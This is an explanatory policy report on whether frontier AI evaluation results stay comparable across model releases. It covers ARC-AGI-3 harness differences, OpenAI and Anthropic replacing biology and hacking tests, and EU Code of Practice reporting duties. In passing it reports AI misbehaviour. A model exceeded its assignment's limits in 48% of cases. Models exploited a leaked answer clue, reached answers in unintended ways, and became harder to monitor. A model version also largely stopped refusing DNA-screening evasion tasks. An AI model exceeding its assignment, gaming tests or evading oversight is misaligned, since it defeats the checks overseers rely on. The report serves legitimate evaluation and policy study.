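# Rules on the consistent reporting of frontier AI model evaluations over time

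## What it takes for test results to be comparable over time

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day, such as OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Their developers test each new model around the time of its release and publish many of the results. These structured tests, called model evaluations, may be sets of questions with known answers, series of tasks done with software tools, or attempts by experts to get past the model's safeguards. Some evaluations measure what a model can do, and others what it tends to do. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch page for a model released in September 2026, describes a test of tendencies in which OpenAI gave models difficult or impossible tasks and counted how often they went beyond the limits of their assignment. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 48% of cases when it ran without its usual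 safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none. Regulators are particularly interested in dangerous-capability tests, which measure abilities that could help someone cause severe harm, for instance in biology or hacking.

Developers run many of these tests themselves. Outside organisations run others, and some governments have their own testing bodies, such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the United States. Much of what the public learns comes from the system card, or model card, which a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests and safeguards. These cards also include tests from outside the company. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), four leading developers reported scores on the ARC-AGI reasoning tests in their model cards in 2025.

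A score for a single model is of limited use. Regulators want to know whether safeguards that were adequate for the last model are still adequate for the next one, which depends on how much the two differ. Researchers and the public want to know how fast abilities are growing, and in which fields. The newer laws and codes call for reports on one model at a time. California's SB 53 requires developers to publish a transparency report when they deploy a new frontier model, and companies that have signed the EU Code of Practice give the EU's AI Office a confidential Model Report. These reports form a record of change only if their results are comparable over time, meaning that a reader can tell from them how much a newer model differs from an older one.

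### Saturation

A test is saturated when models score so near the maximum that it no longer distinguishes between them. Scores on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test that the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, went from the bottom of the scale to the top in under eight months.

The test consists of small turn-based games without instructions. At each step the model receives a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and a list of permitted actions, and it must work out by trial and error what the objects do and what counts as winning. The score depends on efficiency as well as success. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that it compares the number of actions the model uses on each level with a human baseline, and that 100% means the model completed every level of every game at least as efficiently as that baseline. ARC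 Prize derived the baseline from trials with about 500 members of the public.

At launch, every frontier model that ARC Prize tested scored below 1%. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%, according to *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (Buntz, 2026). ARC Prize's *Results*, a running table of scores, lists GPT-5.6 at 7.78% in July, GPT-6 at 99.95% in September and GPT-6.2 at 100.00% in November.

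Differences between models disappear at the top of the scale. GPT-6 Astra, in its most favourable conditions, already used about half as many actions per level as the human baseline. A successor that needed only a quarter as many as the baseline would be a clearly better player, but its score could not exceed 100%. The same thing has happened on ARC-AGI-1, the oldest test in the series, where ten of the models that ARC Prize lists between June and November 2026 scored exactly 98.5%. They include Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, from June, and Claude Fable 5.2, from November. On the harder ARC-AGI-2, Fable 5 scored 89.2% and Fable 5.2 scored 93.8%, an improvement that a reader who saw only the ARC-AGI-1 results would miss.

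### The conditions of a test

GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the same model scored 70.3% on the standard setup, which ARC Prize uses to compare all developers on the same terms.

The two setups differ in their harness, the software around a model that feeds it the task, gives it tools and controls what information from earlier steps it can still use. ARC Prize's standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The alternative, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses the record when a game runs long. This is a considerable advantage in a game whose rules a player must work out over dozens of moves, because the model can build on its earlier reasoning instead of reconstructing it from notes.

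ARC Prize had documented the effect with GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. It ran the model in both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, which sets how much computation the model uses before it answers. The twelve results, given in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, range from 17.5% (standard harness, low effort) to 99.9% (adapter, high effort). The best result on the standard harness was 62.7%.

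The apparent gain over the previous model depends heavily on which of these scores a reader uses. ARC Prize's summary table lists GPT-5.6's 7.78%, from the standard harness, in the same column as GPT-6's 99.95%, from the adapter, and states no setup for either. Those figures suggest a gain of 92 percentage points in eight weeks. With the standard harness for both models, the gain is 55 points, which is still extraordinary, and the other 37 come from using the adapter with the newer model. OpenAI's launch page gave the higher score and called the test saturated, and The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objected that the benchmark's own software produced a much lower one. On the standard harness, the test was still not saturated in December 2026, when the best score, by Faisal's account, was Claude Fable 5.2's 81.2%.

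Comparing both models with the adapter would be just as legitimate, but the older model's starting figure would be higher. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported in July that retaining the reasoning and condensing the record had roughly tripled the score of GPT-5.6 Sol, with no change to the model. Zeng and colleagues raised the score much further with their own harness, in which the model writes the rules of each game as a computer program, checks the program against what happens and plans its moves inside it. On the public set of games, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33% without this harness and 95.35% with it. Part of that rise comes from the scoring method, because Zeng and colleagues reran games that had gone badly, using a higher reasoning effort, and kept the better result. The choice of games also matters, since the 7.78% for the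 same model comes from a separate set that ARC Prize does not publish in full.

OpenAI and ARC Prize disagreed about which setup is the right one. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, OpenAI argued that a benchmark always measures the technical setup along with the model, and that the official harness discarded reasoning that OpenAI's customers can keep. ARC Prize answered that fair comparison requires one standardised approach without provider-specific settings. Both positions are sound, for different purposes. Elicitation is the effort evaluators make to bring out a model's full ability, through prompts, tools, computing time or further training. Measuring how dangerous a model could be requires strong elicitation, because a determined user will not stop at the standard harness, while measuring how much the model has changed requires the same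 elicitation as last time. As elicitation methods improve, a single number cannot serve both purposes. In September 2026 ARC Prize committed to publishing both results on its leaderboard from then on, each labelled with its condition.

Most published results come with far less information. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 100,000 results for 5,816 models. In 96.5% of cases, at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing, such as the prompt format or the limit on answer length. Where a developer and an outside party had both reported on the same thing, the outside parties had provided 16.6% of these settings and the developers none. Readers can seldom compare sources, because only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of the pairs of model and test. Where several organisations had reported results, about half of the cases showed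 differences in scores above the paper's 5% threshold.

### Three kinds of comparison

The dispute over the harness was largely about comparing models from different developers, such as whether OpenAI's model is better than Anthropic's. That comparison requires giving both models the same test under equivalent conditions, and a neutral harness is one way to do this. Comparing versions of one model is a separate task, which a developer can do in a single week with a single test. The versions might be the same model at low and high reasoning effort, or with its safeguards on and off.

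This section concerns comparison over time, in which a new model is compared with its predecessors, usually from the same developer. Developers don't need to share a method for this, as they would for comparison across developers. If OpenAI used its own adapter for every model and never altered it, its results would be comparable with each other, even though nobody could compare them with Anthropic's. However, comparison over time has the added requirement that test conditions stay the same, or that changes to them be recorded, over months or years in which the software, staff and tests all change. Even the 55-point gain on the standard harness rests on the assumption that the harness was the same in July and September.

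### Breaks in series

Statistical offices use the term "break in series" for a change of definition or method that leaves the figures before and after it not directly comparable. The same break occurs in test results when a developer replaces a test or runs the same test under different conditions, as with the 7.78% and 99.95% above.

In a hypothetical case, a developer reports that its older model scored 95% on a test of laboratory knowledge. Because that test is nearly saturated, the developer gives its next model a harder one, and the model scores 73%. The new model's system card includes only the 73% score.

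A reader can infer that the newer model fails about a quarter of the new tasks, and that the new test still leaves room for higher scores. The reader cannot infer that the model has become 22 points worse, or that it has become better, because the two percentages belong to different scales. If the older model had taken the new test, it might have scored 40%, which would make the newer model a great advance. It might also have scored 72%, which would make the two practically equal, or 85%, which would mean the newer model had lost ability. The published figures are consistent with all three cases. Even the claim that the new test is harder needs evidence, which normally comes from giving both tests to the same model.

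Two further results could narrow this down, though the second would be more useful. The newer model's score on the old test would rule out a collapse, but a rise from 95% to, say, 97% would reveal little else, because the old test has almost no room left for improvement. The older model's score on the new test would show the difference directly. OpenAI provided this comparison for its test of whether models exceed their assignment. The test was new with GPT-6 Astra, but OpenAI also ran it on GPT-5.6 Sol, so a reader can compare 48% with zero. ARC Prize keeps its series connected by running many new models on its older tests as well as the latest one. A more formal version of this is the anchor test, which stays unchanged and is run on every new model.

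### Why tests have to change

Evaluators have to change tests as models improve, even though keeping the same test would be the simplest way to avoid breaks in the results, because a test can't distinguish between models that all score near the maximum. If ARC Prize had stopped at ARC-AGI-1, the leading models of late 2026 would all have identical scores. This problem is more serious for tests of dangerous capabilities. Once a model correctly answers nearly every question on a biology test, the test can no longer establish that the model is safe, and an equally high score from the next model doesn't show whether the danger has grown.

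A test can also be too hard to compare the models of its time. In March 2026, every model scored under 1% on ARC-AGI-3, so the test could hardly distinguish between them. By September, OpenAI's models had reached the test's ceiling when run with the adapter. A test of this kind may therefore distinguish well between models for only a matter of months. ARC Prize holds that its benchmarks must advance along with AI, and it plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 to test whether models can come up with new ideas. A test may also need to be replaced because its questions have leaked into training data, evaluators have found errors in it, or a new kind of risk calls for a kind of task it doesn't include.

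A sensible rule on comparability thus has to allow tests to change while keeping the results before and after connected, or at least making the break visible. Four questions bring out how far any given law, code or proposal does so:

1. **Must the developer run the same test again?** If the new model takes at least some of the tests that the old one took, or the old model takes the new ones, there is a direct comparison.
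2. **Must the developer keep the test conditions fixed, or report them?** The same test with a different harness, reasoning effort or number of attempts can produce a different score from an unchanged model.
3. **Is there a common format?** Conditions that one system card gives in a table and the next in a footnote, or nowhere, are hard to match up, however honest both documents are.
4. **Must the developer announce and explain a dropped or changed test?** Without notice, a reader may take a break for a real change in the model, or may not realise that an awkward result has disappeared from the series.

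A duty to repeat a test does little good if the conditions can change without being reported, as the single column of ARC-AGI-3 scores shows. If developers must give notice when they change a test, readers can see where the results stop being comparable, but they can't tell how much the change affected scores unless the developer has also run one model on both the old and new tests. ARC Prize can do all of this because it owns its tests and runs them on everyone's models. When a developer designs, runs and reports its own safety tests, its choices determine whether the results stay comparable over time, except where a rule constrains them.

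## How Anthropic and OpenAI changed their reported safety tests between releases

Since mid-2025, OpenAI and Anthropic have replaced many of the biology and hacking tests in their system cards. OpenAI generally named the tests it dropped and explained why. It also published the previous model's scores on several of the replacements. Anthropic switched to other hacking tests in 2026, after admitting that the existing ones could no longer track progress.

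Both companies use these tests to decide how strong a model's safeguards must be. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on risks of severe harm, has two thresholds, High and Critical. In biology, a model reaches High if it can meaningfully help a novice create a known threat, and Critical if it can help an expert develop a new and highly dangerous one. Anthropic's AI Safety Levels (ASLs) are graded sets of safeguards, and the company has had to decide whether its recent models need ASL-3 or ASL-4.

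### OpenAI's hacking tests

In February 2026 OpenAI tested the hacking ability of GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, in three ways (*GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, 2026). In capture-the-flag challenges, the model had to break into a vulnerable program to retrieve a hidden string. In CVE-Bench, it had to find and exploit real flaws in web applications, and in Cyber Range, it had to carry out a multi-step attack on a simulated network.

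OpenAI used to report capture-the-flag results at high-school, college and professional level. By the release of GPT-5.3-Codex, it reported only the professional results because models had become so capable. GPT-5.3-Codex did no better on the professional challenges than GPT-5.2-Codex. It scored 90% on CVE-Bench, compared with 87% for GPT-5.2-Codex, but technical problems limited the run to 34 of the 40 challenges.

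Cyber Range showed a larger gain, but OpenAI had added four scenarios, which it marked as new. The pass rate across all 15 scenarios rose from 53% for GPT-5.2-Codex to 80%. OpenAI also published each model's result on each scenario, so readers can separate the old scenarios from the new. The number of passes rose from eight to ten on the 11 older scenarios and from zero to two on the four new ones. The combined rate alone would have been misleading for GPT-5.2 Thinking, another earlier model. Its rate of 47% is seven passes out of 15, but it was never tested on the four new scenarios, and it passed 64% of the 11 older ones.

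OpenAI had also patched one of the older scenarios, "Leaked Token", which involves misusing stolen credentials, to remove an unintended weakness. The table shows a pass for GPT-5.2-Codex and a fail for GPT-5.3-Codex, but OpenAI does not state whether it retested the older model on the patched version. The apparent loss of ability may only reflect the change to the test. The commentary below the table also attributes the earlier pass to a different model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

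Seven months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) retired the capture-the-flag set and CVE-Bench because models had saturated them, and gave no final scores for either. Its hacking assessment does not mention Cyber Range, though OpenAI may have announced that test's retirement with one of the models it released in between. OpenAI instead tested GPT-6 Astra on four public tests and two internal ones.

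Some of these tests already leave little room for higher scores. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried. On SRE-Bench, in which a model must work out what a program does without seeing its source code, Astra solved 99.2% of the challenges within four attempts. Astra's card was the first from OpenAI to include SRE-Bench, but the size of the advance is clear because the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 68.7%.

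OpenAI also suspected that Astra's recall of known flaws had inflated its ExploitBench result. The test consists of 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw described, recalled a different one and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built a second version from flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's knowledge cutoff, and ran Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on it. Astra again did far better. In the other internal test, Sandbox Bench, Astra broke into ten of the 22 targets and GPT-5.6 Sol into one.

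OpenAI changed three tests for the Astra card without changing their names. It adjusted the scoring of ExploitBench, which raised scores slightly. It replaced SEC-Bench Pro's public grader, which could not reliably identify the cause of a flaw and so artificially capped scores. It also adopted a version of ExploitGym that keeps the model offline. OpenAI disclosed and explained all three changes, but they mean that Astra's results cannot be compared directly with those in GPT-5.6 Sol's card. In the Astra card's section on harmful requests, OpenAI warns generally against comparing scores across cards and notes that its comparison figures may come from later versions of the older models.

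The safest comparison is between two figures in the same card. Each card compares a model with its immediate predecessor, but readers cannot add up the gains across cards because the hacking tests changed. A longer series comes from Irregular, an outside security company that tests OpenAI's models with its own multi-stage attack exercises, CyScenarioBench. According to the two cards, GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of them, GPT-5.6 Sol solved six out of ten and Astra solved nine out of ten. The cards do not state whether Irregular kept the exercises unchanged, but any change would have to be very large to explain the rise.

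### OpenAI's biology tests

OpenAI changed its biology tests more slowly. The four tests it used for the High threshold in February 2026 were still in use in September. They cover virology, published laboratory protocols (ProtocolQA), protocols that experts wrote for the test (TroubleshootingBench), and tacit knowledge, which people acquire only by doing the work. OpenAI reported two scores for each test because Astra refused to answer some questions.

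| Test | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as successes | OpenAI's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 55.78% | 63.11% | 31% |
| ProtocolQA | 41.36% | 45.37% | 54% |
| Tacit knowledge | 63.33% | 90.00% | 80% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 48.44% | 63.46% | 36.4% |

Astra's result on the tacit-knowledge test depends on how refusals are counted. Judging by the figures, it answered 38 of the 60 questions correctly and refused 16. It falls below the threshold if refusals count as failures and clears it if they count as successes. Excluding the refused questions would give a score of 86%. OpenAI counts refusals as successes to avoid underestimating a model, and attributes most of the very large jumps in some results to safety training rather than greater ability. Such scores can therefore rise over time simply because models refuse more often.

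The virology test had 350 questions in February and 322 in September. OpenAI also changed the expert score it used for comparison, from the median expert's 22.1% to an estimate of what the top fifth of experts achieve. The September card explains the new figure, but does not mention that the comparison or the number of questions had changed.

OpenAI gave early notice that it might drop two of the four tests. In September it said it was considering retiring the tacit-knowledge test and TroubleshootingBench because they might be saturated, and it says it raised the same doubt in July in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). Saturation is less obvious for TroubleshootingBench, on which even the higher score is only 63%. If some of its questions have disputable answers, the practical maximum may be well below 100%, but OpenAI does not give one in the Astra card. The *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum*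 (2026), which OpenAI published in late October for a life-science model, still has a heading for TroubleshootingBench but has none for tacit knowledge.

The changes were greater at the Critical threshold, where OpenAI retired two of three tests and added three. Neither retired test was close to saturation. In one, the model had to identify which of five designed proteins would bind to a target. Astra scored 0.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol 7.6%, against a threshold of 30%. OpenAI found that early versions of Astra had inferred that each set had one correct answer, because a variable in the test environment contained the phrase "single_true". In the other, the model designed DNA sequences. Astra beat a standard design program in 11.27% of cases and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 13.7%, against a threshold of 90%. Another AI model judged those designs, so a rising score might have meant only that newer models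 had learned to imitate the judge's mistakes.

This is the most complete notice of retired tests in the series. OpenAI named the tests, explained their flaws and published final results for the new model and its predecessor. It also ran GPT-5.6 Sol on the replacement tests. Astra scored 0.40 and GPT-5.6 Sol 0.30 on predicting how mutations affect a human protein, where the threshold is 0.60. They scored 0.45 and 0.43 on predicting which bat coronaviruses can enter which mammals' cells, where the threshold is 0.75. On the one test OpenAI kept, about viral shells used in gene therapy, Astra scored 0.528 and GPT-5.6 Sol 0.529. These scores show a much smaller advance in biology than in hacking.

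*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the commentator Mowshowitz (2026), reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's results in November fell slightly for the High threshold and rose slightly overall for Critical. OpenAI also introduced new tests that it called exploratory, which Turner (2026) quotes at length in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*. One measures how well the model predicts which hypotheses an experiment will support. Another has the model run several weeks of simulated laboratory work, and OpenAI has not yet set a threshold for concern. If OpenAI keeps its old tests while it tries out the new ones, both will run side by side for a period before it relies on the new ones.

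For its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, ran both its Virology Capabilities Test and a newer version that is harder to pass by shortcuts. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on each, roughly three points more than GPT-6 Astra. SecureBio's scores exclude refused questions, so they do not match OpenAI's.

Repeating a test also exposed a fault in the safeguards. SecureBio has a task in which a model tries to get dangerous DNA sequences past the screening that DNA suppliers use. With the separate filters switched off, earlier models had refused every request, but the first version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1%. SecureBio reported this to OpenAI, which supplied a version that again refused every request. A new test would also have found the 2.1% refusal rate, but it would not have shown a sudden drop because there would have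 been no earlier results for comparison.

### Anthropic's tests

Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 4 for biological risk in about ten ways in May 2025. The methods described in its *System card* (2025) included questions on virology and weapons, evasion of DNA screening, probing by experts, and trials of whether the model helped people work out how to acquire a bioweapon. Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 gave the kind of help that requires ASL-3 safeguards, and released the model with them.

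When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the model had saturated tests in more than one field. *Anthropic's Opus 4.6 Learned to Play Nice* (2026), a post on the blog gu-log, quotes the system card as saying that the model had "saturated most of our automated evaluations". The rest of the quoted sentence refers to autonomy, a model's ability to work without human help, though some accounts apply it to weapons tests. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* reports that the model had also saturated the hacking tests and knew more biology than Opus 4.5. The difference in biology knowledge suggests that at least some biology tests could still distinguish the two models.

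Opus 4.6 solved about 100% of the hacking challenges in Cybench, a public set, with 30 attempts at each, and 66% of those in another set, CyberGym, on the first attempt. Anthropic conceded in the card that it could no longer use current benchmarks to track progress. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model of the same generation, it still reported Cybench and five other sets, on web applications, cryptography, software exploits, reverse engineering and networks. For Claude Mythos 5.1, released later in the year, Anthropic highlighted four different tests: ExploitBench, ExploitGym, OSS-Fuzz and Firefox 147. It found the model substantially better than Claude Opus 5 on almost all of them.

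Anthropic said when it introduced Mythos 5 and Fable 5 that they are the same model, but that Fable has additional safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and hacking. A hacking score for Fable would therefore measure those safeguards along with the model. A series of scores that switched from one to the other would contain a break, even though the underlying model had not changed.

| Model and field | Kept or rerun | Dropped, added or changed | Stated reason |
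|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, hacking (Mowshowitz) | Cybench about 100%, CyberGym 66% | Existing tests no longer track progress | Saturation |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, hacking (Anthropic) | Opus 5 compared on the same tests | Highlights ExploitBench, ExploitGym, OSS-Fuzz and Firefox 147 | Saturation of earlier tests, conceded with Opus 4.6 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, hacking (OpenAI) | CVE-Bench 90% (GPT-5.2-Codex 87%); Cyber Range 80% (53%) | Four scenarios added, one patched | New attack types; unintended weakness |
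| GPT-5.3-Codex, biology (OpenAI) | Four tests, with no clear gain over GPT-5.2-Codex | No test dropped | None needed |
| GPT-6 Astra, hacking (OpenAI) | GPT-5.6 Sol rerun on new tests, such as SRE-Bench (68.7%; Astra 99.2%) | Capture-the-flag, CVE-Bench and VulnLMP retired without final scores; Cyber Range absent | Saturation for the first two, better tests for VulnLMP, none for Cyber Range |
| GPT-6 Astra, biology, High (OpenAI) | Four tests, three above threshold | Virology questions down from 350 to 322 | None for the virology change |
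| GPT-6 Astra, biology, Critical (OpenAI) | Viral shells 0.528 (GPT-5.6 Sol 0.529) | Two tests retired with final scores, three added | Leaked clue; unreliable judge |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, biology (Turner, Mowshowitz) | High results slightly down, Critical slightly up | Exploratory tests added | To explore further abilities |

### What replaces a lost test

A model that fails an exercise easier than a real attack is unlikely to manage the attack. A pass removes that reassurance but does not prove that the model is dangerous, because the real attack is harder. OpenAI explained this gap for GPT-5.3-Codex. The simulated networks in its tests had no active defenders and less clutter than real ones, so doing very well on all three hacking tests was necessary but not sufficient for a model to count as High.

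GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass the thresholds on all three tests. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High level, but treated it as High because it could not rule that out. The model still failed three of the 15 Cyber Range scenarios, so the tests were not fully saturated, but they could no longer support a lower rating. Fortune (2026) quoted a post by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that described the model as the first that "hits" High, which sounds as if OpenAI had confirmed that level.

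OpenAI had already given a precautionary rating of this kind to ChatGPT agent in biology in July 2025, two months after Anthropic's decision on Opus 4. Such ratings are a reasonable way to choose safeguards, but a poor record of how models' abilities change. OpenAI has rated its flagship models High in biology ever since, so the rating has stayed the same for more than a year, regardless of how their abilities changed. In hacking, OpenAI's rating rose from below High for GPT-5.2-Codex to High and then Critical, which shows the direction of change but not its size.

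A company may also replace a precautionary judgement with a firmer one. Shortly before Astra's release, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability. By the time of the system card, it had concluded that Astra met the threshold. Part of the evidence came from trials in which OpenAI's experts gave Astra real, well-defended software to attack and supervised it without offering ideas. Astra took 29 hours to break into a copy of a browser that lacked some protections, and another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It also took control of an operating system within 12 hours.

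Such a trial is better evidence of danger than a benchmark score, but it is hard to repeat. OpenAI withheld the names of the products and reported the flaws to their makers. Once the makers fix those flaws, the same products will be a different test for the next model.

Other expert judgements give readers even less to compare between releases. For GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI asked two pandemic scientists to draw ideas for new biological threats out of a version without safeguards. Turner quotes their overall verdict that the model struggled to combine known concepts creatively, but OpenAI kept the details secret for safety reasons. Anthropic's view that Opus 4.6 could not easily automate the work of entry-level researchers rested mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff, according to *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* by the evaluation organisation METR. Repeating a survey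 with the same questions would help, but staff may change their idea of what counts as impressive as they work with better models every few months.

Even the numerical tests depend partly on expert opinion. OpenAI's High thresholds in biology come largely from scientists who took the tests, 12 for TroubleshootingBench and 19 for ProtocolQA. Its new Critical thresholds draw on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and OpenAI expects to revise them. A later model could then cross or fall short of a threshold because the threshold had changed.

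Trials with people avoid part of this problem. In an uplift study, one group works with the model and another without it, and researchers compare how well they do. Because the study measures the difference the model made, it remains informative after models have mastered every question set. OpenAI notes that laboratory studies of this kind might still overturn its High rating for Astra in biology. But uplift studies are slow, and two studies with different participants or tasks are no easier to compare than two different benchmarks.

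Anthropic has also relied on an earlier model's assessment. It argued in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 that the model was no more capable overall than Fable 5, which it had already assessed as posing very low alignment risk (risk from the model's own misbehaviour). This argument depends on knowing how far the two models differ, so it needs comparable results more than any of the other arguments do.

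### What the published cards leave out

A developer may keep running a test privately after dropping it from its cards, or leave out a result that might help an attacker. OpenAI describes its public account of Astra's safeguards as a summary of a more detailed internal report. Officials may also know more than the public. OpenAI showed the US government what GPT-5.6 could do before the launch, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), and the EU's AI Office receives the confidential Model Reports. Readers also cannot tell from a card alone whether a developer disclosed something because a law required it.

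Both companies also revise their cards after publication. OpenAI revised Astra's card several times in September 2026, once to correct health-related scores affected by a faulty test setup. Anthropic lowered Opus 4.6's score on a web-search test from 86.81% to 86.57% after finding that the model had reached some answers in unintended ways. Both companies recorded these corrections in a change log, so a reader who finds two scores for the same model and test can see which one is current and why it changed.

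## What the EU Code of Practice requires in a Model Report

OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the EU Code of Practice, so they must send a confidential Model Report on each of their most advanced models to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. This is in addition to the system cards they publish. The Code has strict rules for how a Model Report describes the tests of a single model, but it requires much less about how that model differs from its predecessor, and a developer can usually drop a test between two models without saying so.

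### The AI Act and the Code

Article 55 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, requires providers, the companies that put models on the market, to evaluate general-purpose models with systemic risk. They must do so with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art" (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 55*). Such models are so advanced that they could cause serious harm across the EU. The Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵ operations in training as a proxy for this (Christoph, 2026, *The EU's Real AI Leverage*).

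The two parts of that phrase are in tension. A standardised protocol produces comparable results if evaluators keep using it, but the state of the art changes whenever a better method appears. Article 55 gives neither priority and leaves the detail to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Until such a standard is published, a provider may rely on a code of practice to show that it complies. A provider that follows neither a code nor a standard must convince the Commission that it complies by other adequate means.

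Independent experts wrote the Code, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. The Safety and Security Chapter of Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* sets out the testing duties and applies only to models with systemic risk. Signing is voluntary. The Commission has confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance with the AI Act, but following it is not conclusive proof of compliance. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the Safety and Security Chapter, and Meta is not on the list. The Commission also draws on the Code when it assesses non-signatories' alternative means of compliance, according to GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI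 Act*.

The duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Enforcement starts in 2027 for models already on the market when the duties began, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). In September 2026, after AI agents had broken into outside systems, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

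The European Commission has said that its enforcement for signatories will focus on whether they follow the Code. The Code's exact wording therefore matters more to them than the general phrase in Article 55.

### What a report must contain about each test

A signatory must prepare the Model Report before it puts the model on the market. Measure 7.3(1)(e) requires the report to include all evaluation results relevant to understanding the model's systemic risks. The signatory must describe how it ran the evaluations, which tests and tasks they involved, how it scored them and how it elicited the model's abilities. It must also explain how the scores compare with human baselines, where these exist, across different test settings and "across the model versions".

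This is much more than most published results provide, since nearly all of those that Reuel and colleagues examined lacked at least one basic setting. A report of this kind would have made the dispute over ARC-AGI-3 easier to follow. If OpenAI had considered that test relevant to systemic risk, it would have had to give GPT-6 Astra's scores in both harnesses and explain why they differed.

The word "all" also limits a developer's ability to pick favourable results, but it covers only tests the developer has run. If OpenAI ran its retired capture-the-flag challenges or CVE-Bench on Astra, any relevant results belong in the Model Report, even though the system card omits them. If OpenAI did not run these tests, the AI Office has no results from them to review under Measure 7.3, and the Code does not name any test that a signatory must run.

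Measure 7.3(1)(f) also requires at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five samples show what kind of task a test contains, but not whether the number of questions has changed, as it did in OpenAI's virology test. The AI Office can ask for a larger sample, and the two models' reports might already give the number of questions in their descriptions of the test.

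The AI Office normally gets the report by the time the model goes on the market. If the Office believes the signatory is acting in good faith, it may accept the full report up to 15 business days later. In that case, the signatory must provide an interim report without delay, with its reasons for accepting the risks and any material changes to the wider risk picture. The interim report does not need to contain the test results and methods, so officials may have to wait three weeks after a launch to see them.

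### Versions of one model and successive models

The Code's glossary suggests that the phrase "across the model versions" refers to versions of a single model and is not a general rule on comparability over time. One model can have many versions, such as those adapted for different purposes or those with different tools or safeguards. Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 differ only in their safeguards, so a Model Report would have to compare their scores. It would not have to compare Fable 5 with Fable 5.2 unless the later release also counted as a version of the same model.

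Measure 7.1(1) of the Code requires a high-level description of the model's design, training, capabilities and propensities (its tendencies to behave in certain ways), including how these differ from those of the provider's other models on the market. This is the Code's most direct requirement to compare one model with the next, but it does not call for scores. A provider might well meet it by stating that the new model is substantially better at hacking than its predecessor. The AI Office would then learn the direction of the change but little about its size.

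Measure 7.5 of the Code also addresses change over time. It requires signatories to provide information on developments that materially alter the risk landscape, such as a model's written reasoning becoming harder for people to read. The Commission raised a similar issue in November 2026, when it asked OpenAI and Anthropic about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

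The Code also requires forecasts. A signatory must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of its models has reached, and include this estimate in its Framework, the standing document that describes how it manages risk. The Model Report must describe how future models may differ from current ones. Comparable scores would make these forecasts more reliable and let the AI Office check them afterwards, but the Code doesn't require comparable scores or such checks.

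The AI Office could argue that the duty is broader and covers an older model's score on the same test. Measure 7.3(1) requires any information relevant to understanding the results, and the glossary makes clear that the items it then lists are a minimum. The older score could therefore count as relevant information even though it is not listed.

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) shows how such a question might be settled. It covers only Commitment 8, on responsibility for risk within a company, and interprets that commitment through its wording, context and purpose. If the same method is applied to Measure 7.3, the wording and context support the narrow reading, because the drafters wrote "other models" where they meant other models. The purpose supports the broad reading, and the Code itself calls for interpretation in light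 of its aim of assessing and reducing systemic risk. A signatory that followed the narrow reading would still have a strong defence.

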